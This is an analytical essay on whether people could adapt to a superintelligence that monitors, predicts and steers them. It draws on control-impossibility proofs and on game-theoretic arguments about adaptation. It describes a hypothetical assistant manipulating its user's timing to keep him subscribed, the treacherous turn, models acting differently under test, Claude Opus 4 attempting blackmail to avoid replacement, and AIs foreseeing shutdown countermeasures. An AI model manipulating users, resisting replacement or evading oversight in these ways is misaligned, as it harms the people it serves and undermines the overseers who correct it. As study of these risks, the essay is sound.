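# Whether humans could adapt to a superior intelligence that watches, predicts and manipulates them, and what dependence on it would mean

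## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Human adaptation to superintelligence is mainly a topic in AI safety, but it also involves political philosophy. The question is whether people could keep acting on their own judgement if an AI system far more capable than they are watched them, predicted them and steered their beliefs and actions, and what their position would be if they could not. No such system exists yet, so the debate draws partly on theory and partly on how weaker systems already affect their users.

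The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates most of the problem. A man uses an AI assistant that reads all his messages. He is thinking of moving to a rival service and asks the assistant whether he should. The assistant aims to keep him as a user. It drafts several hundred replies and uses six years of his correspondence to predict how he would react to each. A reply that lists the assistant's good features would keep him about half the time. A reply pointing out, truthfully, that his late father's letters may not transfer cleanly would keep him nine times in ten if it reaches him late on a Sunday, when he is tired. The assistant waits until late on Sunday to send the reply about the letters.

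An assistant can have an "aim" in this sense without desiring anything. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that advertisers, platform operators and model developers can shape an agent's behaviour through contract terms, default settings or commercial incentives, without attacking it. If the developer trained the assistant to increase renewal rates, that would be enough to produce the Sunday message.

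The assistant is running a loop. It observes the man, builds a model that forecasts his reactions, acts by choosing a message, and updates the model with whatever he does next. In symbols, let $h$ stand for everything the assistant has recorded about him and $m$ for a possible message. The assistant sends

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m} \; P(\text{he stays} \mid m, h),$$

which is the message that makes his staying most likely. His reaction then joins $h$, and the next forecast starts from a fuller record.

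A good doctor does much the same thing. She watches a patient, guesses which words will frighten him, picks others, and learns from how he takes them. But she is trying to serve the patient's own ends, whereas the assistant maximises the chance that its user stays. The loop by itself is therefore no evidence of wrongdoing, and someone who saw only the messages might not be able to tell which goal was behind them.

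The man could interfere at each step of the loop. He could stop the assistant from reading his messages, behave in ways that are hard to predict from his record, show its replies to a friend before acting on them, or give it misleading reactions. The open question is how much any of this would help against a system far cleverer than he is.

### Superintelligence, monitoring and steering

Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it more strictly as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The exact threshold matters less here, because steering one person takes skill at modelling people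 and choosing words, and a system could have that skill long before it could outdo a whole research field.

Genewein and colleagues also stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because any intelligence has physical and computational limits. Being far more intelligent than people therefore does not, by definition, mean being able to predict any person. How predictable people are is a separate, empirical question.

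By December 2026 Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Rubinstein ran computer checks and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. AI could also out-persuade expert humans in text conversation (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). But it was not superior in everything. Mollick judged Anthropic's newest model often expert but still well behind people in some areas (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). The evaluation group METR found models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains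 Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Because of that unevenness, the man's assistant may become good at influencing people before it has the all-round judgement that would make its advice worth following.

Monitoring is the observing half of the loop, which means collecting and interpreting what people say and do, continuously and at scale. It need not be secret; the man agreed to let the assistant read his messages, probably because it made the assistant more useful. Steering is the acting half, which means moving people's beliefs or choices towards a target that someone else has set, by any means short of force. The term is deliberately wide enough to include both teachers and confidence tricksters, so explaining what would be wrong with steering requires finer distinctions.

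### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definitions, developed to measure how an AI model influences people. It defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, and deception is a special case of manipulation. Coercion and nudging are related to manipulation but distinct from it, because they act on a person's options or how those options are arranged.

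| Term | How it works | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers facts and sound reasons, with open aims, for the person to weigh | Compare the two services fairly and disclose its own stake |
| Manipulation | Gets round or weakens the person's reasoning, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information | Bring up the father's letters when he is too tired to think it through |
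| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | Tell him the letters will vanish, when they will not |
| Coercion | Restricts the person's options by force | Lock his archive until he renews |
| Nudging | Changes how the choice is laid out | Make renewal the default and put cancellation three menus down |

Other papers define these terms differently, mostly by giving "persuasion" a narrower and more respectable meaning. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* reserves the word for open appeals to a person's conscious deliberation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents influencing one another, uses it for information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. It treats deception as a separate skill, since a deceiver has to know what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent. The wide sense of "persuasion" is more useful here, but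 it means that the claim "AI is more persuasive than people" leaves open whether the AI was giving better reasons or exploiting weaknesses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but notes that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. The Sunday message shows why the line is hard to draw. Everything in it is true, and the man would want to know that the letters may not transfer cleanly. The problems are the aim he cannot see and the hour the assistant chose. It would be hard to object to the same words sent on a Tuesday morning with a line disclosing the assistant's interest in the answer.

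The text and effect of a message are not enough to classify it as persuasion or manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour shifted after talking to a model. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because the shifts could have come from ordinary persuasion as well as from manipulative cues. People who have changed their minds also have difficulty telling which of the two changed them.

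Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to the person's ability to deliberate, and on their account every manipulation attempt causes some. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the new belief or choice goes against the person's interests. The European Union's AI Act leans towards outcomes, since it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. If the man stays with his assistant and is quite content, nothing has gone wrong by an outcome test, but the assistant has still treated him badly by a process test. This disagreement matters much more when the system steering him is benevolent and usually right.

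### Adaptation, and who does the adapting

In this report, adaptation means a change in what people do that restores their ability to pursue their own ends when a superior intelligence tries to steer them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use the word more broadly for any response to a deployed system, including pilots losing some of their flying skill because they rely on autopilot. That response matters for predicting human behaviour, but it is closer to the opposite of adaptation in the narrower sense, because it leaves the pilots less able to act for themselves.

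One person can adapt alone. The man might resolve never to answer the assistant on a Sunday, or ask his sister what she thinks. Institutions can also adapt, in ways he cannot. A regulator could require assistants to disclose their stake in a user's decision, or require every service to export archives intact, which would take away the lever altogether. Trivedi and colleagues cite financial regulators, who have repeatedly changed their rules in response to algorithmic trading.

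Assisted adaptation relies on another AI system. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an early example, an interface that shows people the manipulative tactics in the language model they are talking to. Such help might scale with the threat, unlike human vigilance. But the man now has to trust a second system that he understands no better than the first and whose maker may have its own reasons for wanting him to switch.

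### Four conditions for adapting

Adapting seems to require four things, whoever does it. The list is a working scheme for sorting the arguments, not an established result.

1. Someone notices the steering.
2. Another response is available.
3. There is time to use it before the harm becomes irreversible.
4. The response is one that the other side has not already allowed for.

Noticing manipulation is hard, since *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes the most dangerous kind as the one whose targets do not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting. But noticing does not have to mean identifying individual messages. A man who never catches a manipulative message can still make it a rule to sleep on every decision because he suspects that such messages exist. An auditor with ten thousand conversations could find a pattern that no user would see in one, such as that the assistant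 tends to bring up dead relatives late on Sundays.

Once he has noticed, he needs an alternative that is cheap enough to use. If every rival service runs on the same model, or his employer insists on this one, noticing does him little good. Refusing all AI advice is a response of a sort, but he may lose his job for it.

To adapt in time, people have to act before the damage can no longer be undone. The usual comparison, between how fast machines and people change, is therefore a little misleading. Trivedi and colleagues observe that developers can change an AI system in days, while new skills, routines, laws and norms take people weeks, months or years. The man who renewed this month can still cancel next month. But a society that has closed the offices that checked its AI systems, and lost the skills to check them, may not get another chance to adapt, even if the loss took decades.

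A *superior* intelligence makes the most difference to the requirement that the response be one the other side has not allowed for. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a work on the legal status of AI, raises the possibility that a true superintelligence would predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it. In that case the man's rule about Sundays achieves nothing, because the assistant foresaw it and has a different message ready for Monday. Trivedi and colleagues argue in the other direction. People who expect a system to predict them react to the prediction, so the forecast influences the behaviour it was supposed to describe, and a model built on their past conduct stops fitting. Both can happen. Which effect prevails probably depends on how large the gap in ability is and how many people are reacting at once, and neither paper settles the question for a gap as large as superintelligence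 implies.

Even meeting all four conditions may not be enough. The man could see through the message, have a better service to switch to and all the time he needs, and still stay because switching is a nuisance.

### Two questions and three answers

The subject therefore contains two questions: whether people could adapt, and what it would mean if they could not. The first question has three main answers.

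- People could not adapt, because a far more capable system would foresee and counter what they tried.
- People and institutions would adapt, because they change their behaviour in response to any system that exploits it, and those changes spoil the system's predictions.
- People would become dependent without anyone manipulating them, because they would hand over one decision after another to a system that usually decides better.

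Trivedi and colleagues supply much of the case for adaptation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) covers both pessimistic answers in its description of a camp of experts that expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence. Some in that camp imagine a sudden takeover by a system that had seemed cooperative. Others imagine people gradually ceding control as AI replaces them across economic, political and social life. The gradual route can bypass the four conditions, because if nobody is steering, there is no steering to notice or resist.

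What it would mean to be unable to adapt is a different kind of question from whether humans could adapt, and more facts about persuasion will not answer it. It includes comparisons with zoo animals and pets, and the worry about domination, which means living under a power that could interfere at will even if it never does. If the system were benevolent, answering one question would not settle the other. People might be unable to resist it and yet be better off than before by their own account, although the system could shape that account.

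## The case that people could not adapt to a far greater intelligence

The best-known defenders of this view started from the related question of whether humans could control a superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks they could not. He told the podcast Triggernometry (2026), "You cannot indefinitely control something smarter than you." In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he collects impossibility results from fields including control theory and physics, and concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI.

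In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that an advanced system might have. A system with that power could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it and persuade governments to serve its goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humans would by default lose control of a superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Part of their case is that human minds have weaknesses nobody knows about yet. In a talk that Amadori and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky reasoned that the brain is "a great place to exploit" because we do not understand exactly how it works.

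Adapting to a system requires less than controlling it, because people only have to remain able to pursue their own ends, not decide what the system does. Farmers cannot control the weather, but they adapt to it well enough to eat. Unlike the weather, a superintelligence might study people and plan around them, so an argument that people could not control it is also a serious argument that they could not adapt to it.

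None of these writers sets out the case against adaptation as a single chain, but their claims fit together like this:

1. It models us better than we model it.
2. It acts faster than we can respond.
3. Good steering leaves no sign for people to learn from.
4. It can foresee our countermeasures and allow for them.
5. One irreversible loss is enough, so people would have to succeed every time.

If all five claims hold, people fail to notice the steering, run out of time, or respond in a way the system has already planned for. Definitions and logic can establish only part of this, mainly that people could not fully model a superintelligence. The rest depends on facts about people, machines and institutions.

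### Who can predict whom

Yampolskiy gives a short proof that people could not predict a superintelligence, first in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) and again in the 2022 paper. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

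Yampolskiy's proof assumes that predicting a decision takes as much intelligence as making it. That is doubtful for easy cases, since anyone can predict that a superintelligent driver will brake before a cliff. But it is plausible for the full range of a system's decisions, and Yampolskiy claims only that people cannot predict "precisely and consistently" what the system will do. He accepts that they could still do better than chance.

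The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, knew that it would try to win but not which move it would make on a given turn. Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that he could likewise predict that he would lose to a stronger machine, but not which moves would beat him: "If I could, I would be at that level." Writers around MIRI call this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As an agent becomes more intelligent, we should be less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

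Knowing a system's goal helps people resist it. Suppose a man's AI assistant brings up his father's letters to get him to renew his subscription. He could not have guessed that it would do this. But if he knows that it is designed to secure renewals, he can guess that whatever it tells him about rival services will favour staying, and he can get that information elsewhere. This defence fails if he is wrong about the goal.

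The case against adaptation also requires that a superintelligence could predict people, and Yampolskiy's proof does not support that claim. Even if a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one, the greater mind may still be unable to predict the lesser. A chess engine can beat a beginner every time without being able to predict his next blunder, because it can find a strong reply to whatever he plays.

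Some of the results that Yampolskiy collects count against the claim that a superior intelligence could predict people. He quotes the economists Foster and Young, who proved that in some strategic situations perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict one another from observed actions alone. He adds that predicting what humans want may be harder still, because humans are not perfectly rational. He presents this as a problem for AI that is meant to learn to serve us, but it would also hinder an AI that tried to manipulate us. However, the result covers only certain situations, and an assistant that has read six years of a man's letters can learn from more than his actions.

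It could be easier for a superior intelligence to steer people than to benefit them. Research on how machines could infer human values has shown that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person values, because many combinations of values and reasoning errors would produce the same behaviour. For example, a man may keep subscribing to an AI assistant because he likes it, or because he dislikes it but finds it too much trouble to cancel. The assistant would need to know which reason is true to help him, but to get him to renew, it would need to predict what he will do next, and his past behaviour is direct evidence of that.

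The essay *The Power of Intelligence* argues that there are limits to how well the human brain can be predicted, however intelligent the predictor. Such limits would protect people only if they were low enough, and only measurement can show whether they are. A system can steer people by predicting which of two messages is more likely to work, without forecasting their whole lives.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

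Yampolskiy's proof that complete control is impossible starts with a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" The car's response depends on which of Yampolskiy's four types of control applies. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when that is safe. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes him to the gym because it infers that he would benefit from a workout.

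Yampolskiy argues that explicit control cannot be complete by imagining the order "Disobey!", which an AI would fail to follow whether it obeyed or disobeyed. The logic is sound but matters little in practice, since a human employee could not follow that order either, and companies still manage their staff. His point about the other kinds of control matters more. As the car relies more on its own judgement of what is good for the passenger, the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy accepts that people could compromise by trading some capability for some control, and that such a system could be very useful at limited risk, but he denies that it could guarantee both safety and control.

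The most mathematical results come from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot work out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this "halting problem" to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will harm people.

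Suppose that someone had a perfect checker, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, which reports whether program $R$ will harm people when it runs on input $D$. Now take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program called $\text{HaltHarm}$. It first runs $T$ on $I$, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. It reaches the harmful part only if $T$ stops. Therefore

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{TRUE} \iff T \text{ stops on } I.$$

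The harm checker would then solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to advanced AI and concludes that no verifier could certify safe behaviour over every possible input. It also notes that the theorem does not cover facts about how a program is built, such as whether its description has at most 100 states.

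These theorems are about procedures that have to work for *every* program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes this its main point. Some individual programs are still predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

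Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build one that does not run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved do not require that ability. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as its designers intend. But they show that designers could build provably aligned systems from provably aligned operations, so they want safety to come from the architecture instead of a later inspection.

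Yampolskiy agrees that designers could in theory build a system they can analyse, but doubts they will. A large machine-learning conference draws 10,000 people, and its safety workshop about 100. He estimates that safety researchers would have at most a 9% chance of building the first general AI, even if each were ten times as productive as other researchers. Otherwise, people would have to deal with whatever system was easiest to build.

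This is a rough estimate from conference attendance, and it has a gap. A system that nobody designed for safety is still one particular system, which researchers can test and study, so the theorems do not rule out learning a good deal about it. It may be very hard to analyse without being mathematically impossible to analyse. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is fair in allowing that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions while adding that this gives no general guarantee.

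The theorems also apply to the superintelligence. Turing remarked that a man with paper, pencil, rubber and strict discipline is in effect a universal machine, so no procedure, even one run by a superintelligence, could predict everything he might do. In practice neither side needs perfect prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate checks could still work, with an error rate that can be made as small as one likes but never zero. A manipulator can tolerate errors because a message that works nine times in ten is still very effective, but people defending themselves can tolerate only errors they can recover from.

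### Speed

Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to gain ability quickly by human standards. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he infers that strategies that rely on humans reacting to AIs and restraining them will probably fail in the long run.

Steering people, though, has to happen partly at human speed. The man's assistant can draft several hundred replies in a moment, but then it has to wait for him to read one, think about it and decide. To change public opinion in a country about a war, a system would have to wait for people to talk to their friends.

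Speed would help the system more with experiments. It could try different messages on ten million users in one evening and know by morning which ones worked. A regulator who spent a year studying one of those messages might be studying one the system had long since stopped using.

People can partly make up for this by deciding things in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can control a system effectively without approving every action. Limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can provide some of that control. An assistant without permission to renew a contract cannot get around that limit by acting quickly, although it may still persuade its user to renew the contract.

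Compulsory delays may even slow a superintelligence proportionally more than a weaker system, according to the simulations in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). If two systems must each wait three months for approval, one that needs ten months to work out its plan can keep planning during the wait, while one that finishes its plan in a day has to spend the remaining time waiting. The paper concludes that manipulating people would not be enough to take control, because the transfer of control would still have to pass institutional and technical checks.

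That conclusion depends on how well the checks work. The paper concedes that its measures could not stop a system that evaded them before anyone had responded and then acted immediately. People also operate many of these checks, and a system good at manipulation would target those people first. A fixed waiting period that no single official can waive leaves less room for manipulation than a check that relies on an official's approval.

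### Steering that leaves no sign

People usually find out that advice was bad because something goes wrong. This depends on feedback, meaning information independent of the adviser that shows whether its advice was right. Yampolskiy quotes a point from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby that explains why this could fail. Some regulators get information about a disturbance only through the error it causes. A simple thermostat, for example, responds to an open window only when the room gets colder. If the temperature never changed, the thermostat would have no information to act on.

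Someone steering people could exploit this by making sure nothing ever seems to go wrong. The man renews, the assistant works well, and he never finds out that the other service would have suited him better, so he has no error to learn from.

Yampolskiy gives a more familiar example, fake videos, in the interview with Triggernometry. Once someone explains how they spotted a fake, its maker can use the explanation to improve the next one. If people can spot fakes by counting fingers, the next model will draw hands with five fingers. Developers train these models in a similar way, by pairing a system that makes fakes with one that tries to detect them, and he expects the detector to end up doing no better than chance.

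He later mentions that his family has private passwords so that his children can tell whether they are talking to him or to a deepfake. The password works however good the fake is, because it does not depend on finding a flaw in the video. His argument shows that people may lose the ability to detect manipulation by examining a message, but his family checks the sender instead. The man with the assistant could do something similar by comparing his choices with those of people who use a different assistant or none. That would stop working if everyone used the same assistant, because it would be steering everyone he could compare himself with.

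Software has trouble detecting manipulation too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on filters meant to protect AI agents from malicious instructions. The filters did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context of a request. Fixed rules either let such attacks through or blocked legitimate requests. People face the same dilemma. If the man ignores everything his assistant says about his father's letters, he is safe from the Sunday message but misses a true warning.

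Bostrom's version of the problem is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it. People would judge the AI by its good behaviour, and that would mislead them. Yampolskiy thinks current models already show the beginnings of this, since they detect tests and behave differently in them. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it.

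But we know about these cases because researchers caught them. They are evidence both that AI systems will deceive people and that the deception of today's systems leaves signs. We need more evidence to know whether those signs will fade as systems improve, and whether they will fade faster than detection methods improve.

### Countermeasures that it has foreseen

Tam Hunt and Yampolskiy argue in an essay for the magazine *Nautilus* that people could not simply unplug a dangerous AI. Copies of it would exist in many places, they write, and a superintelligence would anticipate every way of unplugging it and counter each one.

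A person can anticipate a move and still have no answer to it. A chess player, for example, can see checkmate coming three moves ahead and be unable to prevent it. A superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. Superior intelligence helps more in games that leave more room to outplay an opponent. Chess leaves a lot, and influencing a person over several years probably leaves far more.

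That suggests the weaker side could help itself by limiting the moves available in the game. Suppose the man tells his sister to cancel his subscription on the first of the month unless he asks her not to, face to face. Even if the assistant fully understands this arrangement, it still has to get him to visit his sister and argue for keeping the subscription. It might succeed, but the arrangement makes its task harder without depending on secrecy or on the man being clever.

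The strongest objection to this strategy is that the human mind may have unknown weaknesses. If some sequence of words could make almost anyone do almost anything, the assistant would use it on the man and then on his sister. In role-plays that began in 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its way out of a sealed box. The Spectator reports that at least two gatekeepers let it out, but the transcripts remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded them.

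Yampolskiy quotes a general argument from MIRI's work on what it calls "strong cognitive uncontainability". Human psychology is complicated and has many unknown pathways, and the exploits that people have found in it were often surprising. We should therefore expect a superintelligence to find more, including some that we would not understand even if we glimpsed them in advance. MIRI also argues from history that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain.

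We understand the brain too poorly to set a firm limit on what words could do to it, so we should not rule out powerful exploits, but our ignorance is a weak reason to assume that they exist. The surprising weaknesses psychologists have found, such as optical illusions and framing effects, tend to shift a perception or a choice in a particular setting. That is a much smaller effect than making someone act against everything they care about. A superintelligence would also have to discover the stronger exploits, probably by experimenting on people, and somebody might notice the experiments.

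OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he expects AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. If he is right, researchers will be able to measure how much persuasion improves with ability while the systems are still weak enough to study. The hidden-exploit argument would be weaker if persuasive power levelled off, and stronger if it kept growing, especially on decisions that people care about and have time to consider.

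### One loss that cannot be undone

Yampolskiy compares the search for permanently safe AI to the search for a perpetual motion machine. He told Triggernometry that the system would have to make no mistakes at all, because a single mistake "could be the last one". In the 2022 paper he proposes a general rule that every security system will eventually fail, even if it has not failed yet.

Some arithmetic shows when this is true. Let $p$ be the chance of an irreversible loss in any one year. If the years are independent and $p$ never changes, the chance of getting through $n$ years without such a loss is

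$$(1-p)^n,$$

which falls towards zero as $n$ grows. With a risk of 1% a year, people would have about a 37% chance of getting through a century.

The result changes if people learn to reduce the risk. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth each year, the chance of never suffering the loss is about 82%. In general, that chance stays above zero if the yearly risks add up to a finite total and the loss is not certain in any year. Yampolskiy's rule therefore holds only if the risk does not fall fast enough, and whether it falls is much the same question as whether people can adapt. The numbers are only illustrations, and the risk could also rise as systems become more capable.

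The man's renewal is reversible, and even a rigged election can be followed by an honest one, as long as people still have independent courts, reliable information and some way to remove those in charge. People could not recover from losing these means of correction. A superintelligence might therefore manipulate people many times without causing the irreversible loss this argument depends on, though enough small losses could add up to one.

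Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to a space mission. In a review of their book, Steven Adler illustrates the comparison with the Mars Polar Lander, which appears to have crashed in 1999. Engineers can only approximate the real conditions in their tests before a craft enters the Martian atmosphere. People would likewise have to prepare for a superintelligence by practising on weaker systems, which might behave differently.

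NASA later landed other craft on Mars, partly because its engineers survived the loss of a probe and kept their jobs. The comparison therefore depends on whether people would experience failures they could survive and learn from before one they could not survive. According to a review of the book in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open what will happen before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If weaker systems manipulate people in ways that somebody detects and reverses, people will get practice at dealing with manipulation, but that practice may be worth little if the ability to manipulate arrives suddenly or looks quite different in a superintelligence.

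## The case that people and institutions would adapt

People tend to change a habit when someone else profits from it. Early web spammers exploited the way Google's PageRank algorithm counted links. Search engines changed their rankings, spammers found ways around the changes, and this has continued for decades. Trivedi and colleagues think that an AI system trying to exploit people would face the same problem, and that greater ability could make it worse. Their paper is the fullest technical statement of the case for adaptation.

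Critics use the term "solipsistic" AI for a system that its developers train as if nothing else in the world could respond to it. In the extreme case, such a system could predict everything except how people will react to it.

### From a fixed world to a game

Researchers often model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical picture of making one decision after another. It contains a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The system follows a policy $\pi$, which is its way of choosing actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

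$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the system gets at step $t$ when it follows $\pi$.

In this model, $P$ and $R$ stay the same whatever policy the system follows. That is reasonable for a maze, whose walls do not move when someone learns the route. But for the man's assistant, $P$ includes the chance that he renews after reading a given message, and he can change that chance. If he works out why the assistant keeps mentioning his father's letters, he may stop reacting to them.

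Trivedi and colleagues therefore write the rule as $P_\pi$ to show that it now depends on the policy. The better model is a Markov game, in which several actors each have their own actions and rewards, and what happens next depends on all their actions. Each actor's best policy therefore depends on what the others do.

They call the change "endogenous non-stationarity" if the system's own deployment causes it, through other people's reactions. A shop that sells less ice cream in January also faces a changing world, but the shop did not cause the winter. The "train-test-deploy gap" is the difference between how well a policy does on historical data and how well it does once others have reacted:

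$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi).$$

A policy is "self-undermining" when adjusting it to do better on the old data makes it do worse in the deployed world. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, this means that

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0.$$

### A tactic that wears out

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A company sends the message about lost letters to a share $x$ of the customers who are thinking of leaving, and sends the others a fair comparison of the two services. In the company's old data, the letters message keeps 90% of the people who get it and the fair comparison keeps 50%. The forecast is

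$$J_{\text{train}}(x) = 0.5(1-x) + 0.9x = 0.5 + 0.4x,$$

so the company should apparently send the letters message to everyone.

But customers talk to each other. Suppose that the message's success rate falls to $0.9 - 0.8x$ as more of them learn about it. Then the company actually keeps

$$J_{\text{deploy}}(x) = 0.5(1-x) + (0.9-0.8x)x = 0.5 + 0.4x - 0.8x^2.$$

| Customers who get the letters message | Forecast from old data | Kept once customers react |
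|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 60% | 55% |
| Half | 70% | 50% |
| All | 90% | 10% |

After 25% of customers have received the message, sending it to more of them raises predicted retention but lowers actual retention. If every customer gets it, the company keeps only 10% of them, far fewer than if it had been honest with everyone, presumably because people resent the trick.

The result depends on how much customers learn. If full use cut the success rate by only 10 percentage points, instead of 80, the company would do best by sending the message to everyone, and it would keep 80% of its customers. The tactic undermines itself here only if full use cuts the success rate by more than 20 points.

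### What the proof assumes

The paper's appendix sketches a proof of a more general version. It assumes that other actors "best-respond", meaning that each does whatever is best for them given the system's policy, and that their responses change smoothly as the policy changes. It also assumes that the policy would keep gaining if nobody reacted, and that people's reactions hurt whoever deployed the system. The chain rule then splits the effect of a small change in the policy into two parts:

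$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{gain if nobody reacts}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j} \frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \pi_j}\cdot\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}}_{\text{loss from reactions}}.$$

If the reactions are large enough, the loss outweighs the gain and the policy is self-undermining.

This is correct, but the proof assumes that people would react strongly to a superintelligence, which is the part that matters most for adaptation. Trivedi and colleagues do give a reason to expect strong reactions, which is that people have more to gain from changing their behaviour when a system takes more from them. That seems right for a shopper who sees the price go up, but it is much less clear for the man, who does not know that he has lost anything.

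To best-respond, people also have to know what they are responding to. The man can learn to distrust sentimental warnings, but suppose the real pattern is that he agrees to almost anything after a long phone call with his brother. He can't abandon a pattern he doesn't know he has, and the assistant can search six years of messages for such patterns.

The proof does not establish the main text's claim that harder exploitation makes others adapt *faster*, because it includes no measure of how long people take to react. The claim is still plausible, since a tactic used more often has more chances to be exposed. Suppose that one use in 100,000 leads a customer to work out the trick and publicise it. A company that uses the trick 1,000 times a day can expect to use it for about 100 days before being exposed, and one that uses it 10,000 times a day for about ten. Either way, the company tries the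 trick on roughly 100,000 people first, so earlier exposure does not mean that fewer people fall for it.

Some of the paper's examples do not fit the assumption that reactions hurt the deployer. It reports research in which habitual GPS users formed weaker mental maps, and as their skills fade they depend on GPS more. Trivedi and colleagues count this as a sign of self-undermining, but a company that earns money whenever people open its maps would benefit from that dependence. Similarly, drivers whose insurer monitors their speed and braking may react by driving the way the insurer wants, to get a lower premium.

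### Steering that allows for the reaction

A company that knew how its customers would react would send the letters message to only a quarter of them. It would then keep 55% of its customers, instead of the 50% it would keep by being honest. Because only heavy steering undermines itself, the company could keep steering a little indefinitely.

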